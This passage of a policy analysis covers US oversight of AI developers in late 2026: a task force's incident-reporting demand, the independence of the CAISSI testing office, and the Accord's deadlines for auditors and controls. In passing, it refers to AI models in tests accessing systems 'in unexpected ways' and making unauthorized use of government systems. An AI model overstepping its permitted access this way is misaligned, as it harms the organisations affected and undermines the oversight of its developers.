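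Anthropic had promised in September to monitor its tests more thoroughly and to publish regular findings about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it would report and when. The October disclosures may have resulted from that effort. Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

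### Whether reporting became a legal duty

The Force responded on 9 October, the day Anthropic contacted it. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement to Axios. "It is a critical national security obligation." They wanted Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public immediately and to help anyone it had harmed. They also demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately, repair the damage and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

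Curi and colleagues called this a mandate and wrote that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary "at least in name". A legal duty to report needs a basis in law, but the Force cited no statute, regulation or executive order. It mentioned a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, apparently the Accord, and told companies to "honor their obligations". The Accord's request that companies fix the problems they find would not explain a duty to notify the government, and the Accord could not bind the many AI companies that never signed it.

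The Force also left out most of what a company would need to know to comply. It did not define an incident, so the demand could apply to a break-in or to a chatbot giving someone bad advice. It did not say how many hours "immediately" allows, or whether the time runs from the event, the first suspicion or the end of an investigation. It named no office to receive reports from other companies. On penalties, it warned only that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

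On this evidence, the statement did not create a legal duty. A company that did not disclose an incident would have defied the Force, but the Force had identified no rule that the company would have broken.

Large developers still had reasons to obey. Officials could threaten to use export controls, as they had against Anthropic in June. Ferguson's presence suggests that the FTC could also have grounds to sue a company that publicly signs the Accord and then ignores it, because the company might be misleading its customers. No court has tested that argument, and it would not apply to companies that made no promise. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand "a rare effort" by the administration to exert more power over AI companies, which is a more accurate description than "mandate".

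The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, six days after it issued the demand. It adopted a charter that started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force had therefore ordered companies to report before the government had built a system to receive the reports.

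According to a White House account, participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and what the Force called "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of a working group on the Accord.

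The administration reacted more strongly to the visa applications than it had in July to the Hugging Face breach, although the breach was far more serious. In July it had publicly done little more than monitor the situation. By October it had a task force whose job was to respond, and one of the organisations affected was a federal department. Disclosures had also accumulated over the summer, which may be why the Force addressed its demand to all AI companies and not just Anthropic. Anthropic's call explains the timing of the demand better than its scope.

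### Who CAISSI answers to

The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, does much of the federal government's work of judging the technical reports that officials receive. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser. A Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the office, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

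In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former government officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), does not identify the office, so this may be a later stage of the same plan or a separate request.

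Critics worried that the White House might alter or play down CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. An administration in a dispute with a developer could also press for a harsher evaluation than the evidence supports. Commerce had already cited an official evaluation to defend its suspension of Anthropic's models. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge.

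Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money, both of which it needed. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart received. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute was filling in.

CAISSI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without these reports, the dispute over the office's independence is harder to settle, because outside researchers cannot compare its results with their own and look for signs of political influence. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding, but such evidence would be unlikely to emerge while the findings are unpublished.

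The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and the science advisers' report, and said Trump would ensure continued American leadership in AI. Because Congress had never written CAISSI into law, the administration could change whom the office's staff reported to without anyone else's approval.

### Dates for auditors and controls

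The companies accepted no deadlines when they signed the Accord, and by early November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor their progress. On 3 December the Force's leaders and Kratsios met representatives of the six signatories, and the White House published the results that evening. xAI now appeared under the name of its parent company, SpaceX. The table matches the dates in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, to the four layers of the Accord.

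| Layer of the Accord | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

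The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording fits the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At the meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's view that weaknesses AI companies had recently found in cryptography did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

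The dates made the Accord easier to check. By January anyone could ask a company whether it had hired an auditor and, if so, which one. But the pledges remained voluntary, and the companies accepted no deadline for finishing the audits. A board committee meeting on 31 January might have no audit to read and would be reviewing standards the company had only just adopted.

The commitments also leave to negotiation which records an auditor may see, how independent it must be, and whether anyone outside the company will read its findings. An auditor hired on terms like those OpenAI set for outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach could meet the December deadline and still miss the most important incidents. Each company may also write its own minimum standards, so six companies could each pass by meeting a different standard.

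### Speed and enforcement

The administration's best argument is that it acted while Congress was still negotiating. Six companies signed the Accord ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, and nine weeks later they accepted dates. Officials can also revise a commitment at the next meeting, which they could not do with a statute. Companies may speak more openly to officials in private than to a regulator preparing a case. Anthropic went to the State Department and the Force before it published its October report.

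The administration moved fastest when asking for promises and more slowly on the details that would let anyone test them. By early December, four months after officials showed companies the August framework, the Force was less than halfway through its 120 days. Some of those details are difficult to work out, and a task force created in the autumn could hardly have settled them by Christmas. But publishing the definition of a covered model, or an address for incident reports, would not have required a long study.

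Anthropic's disclosures show that a developer may come forward even when no statute requires it. But it is unclear from them how many similar incidents other developers have found and kept quiet about, which would help lawmakers decide whether a law is necessary.

The Force may also have discouraged companies from reporting incidents. The 2022 cyber reporting law keeps companies' reports confidential and out of court, but the Force offered Anthropic no such protection. On the day Anthropic reported the incidents, the Force publicly described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. It announced no specific penalty for companies that don't report incidents.
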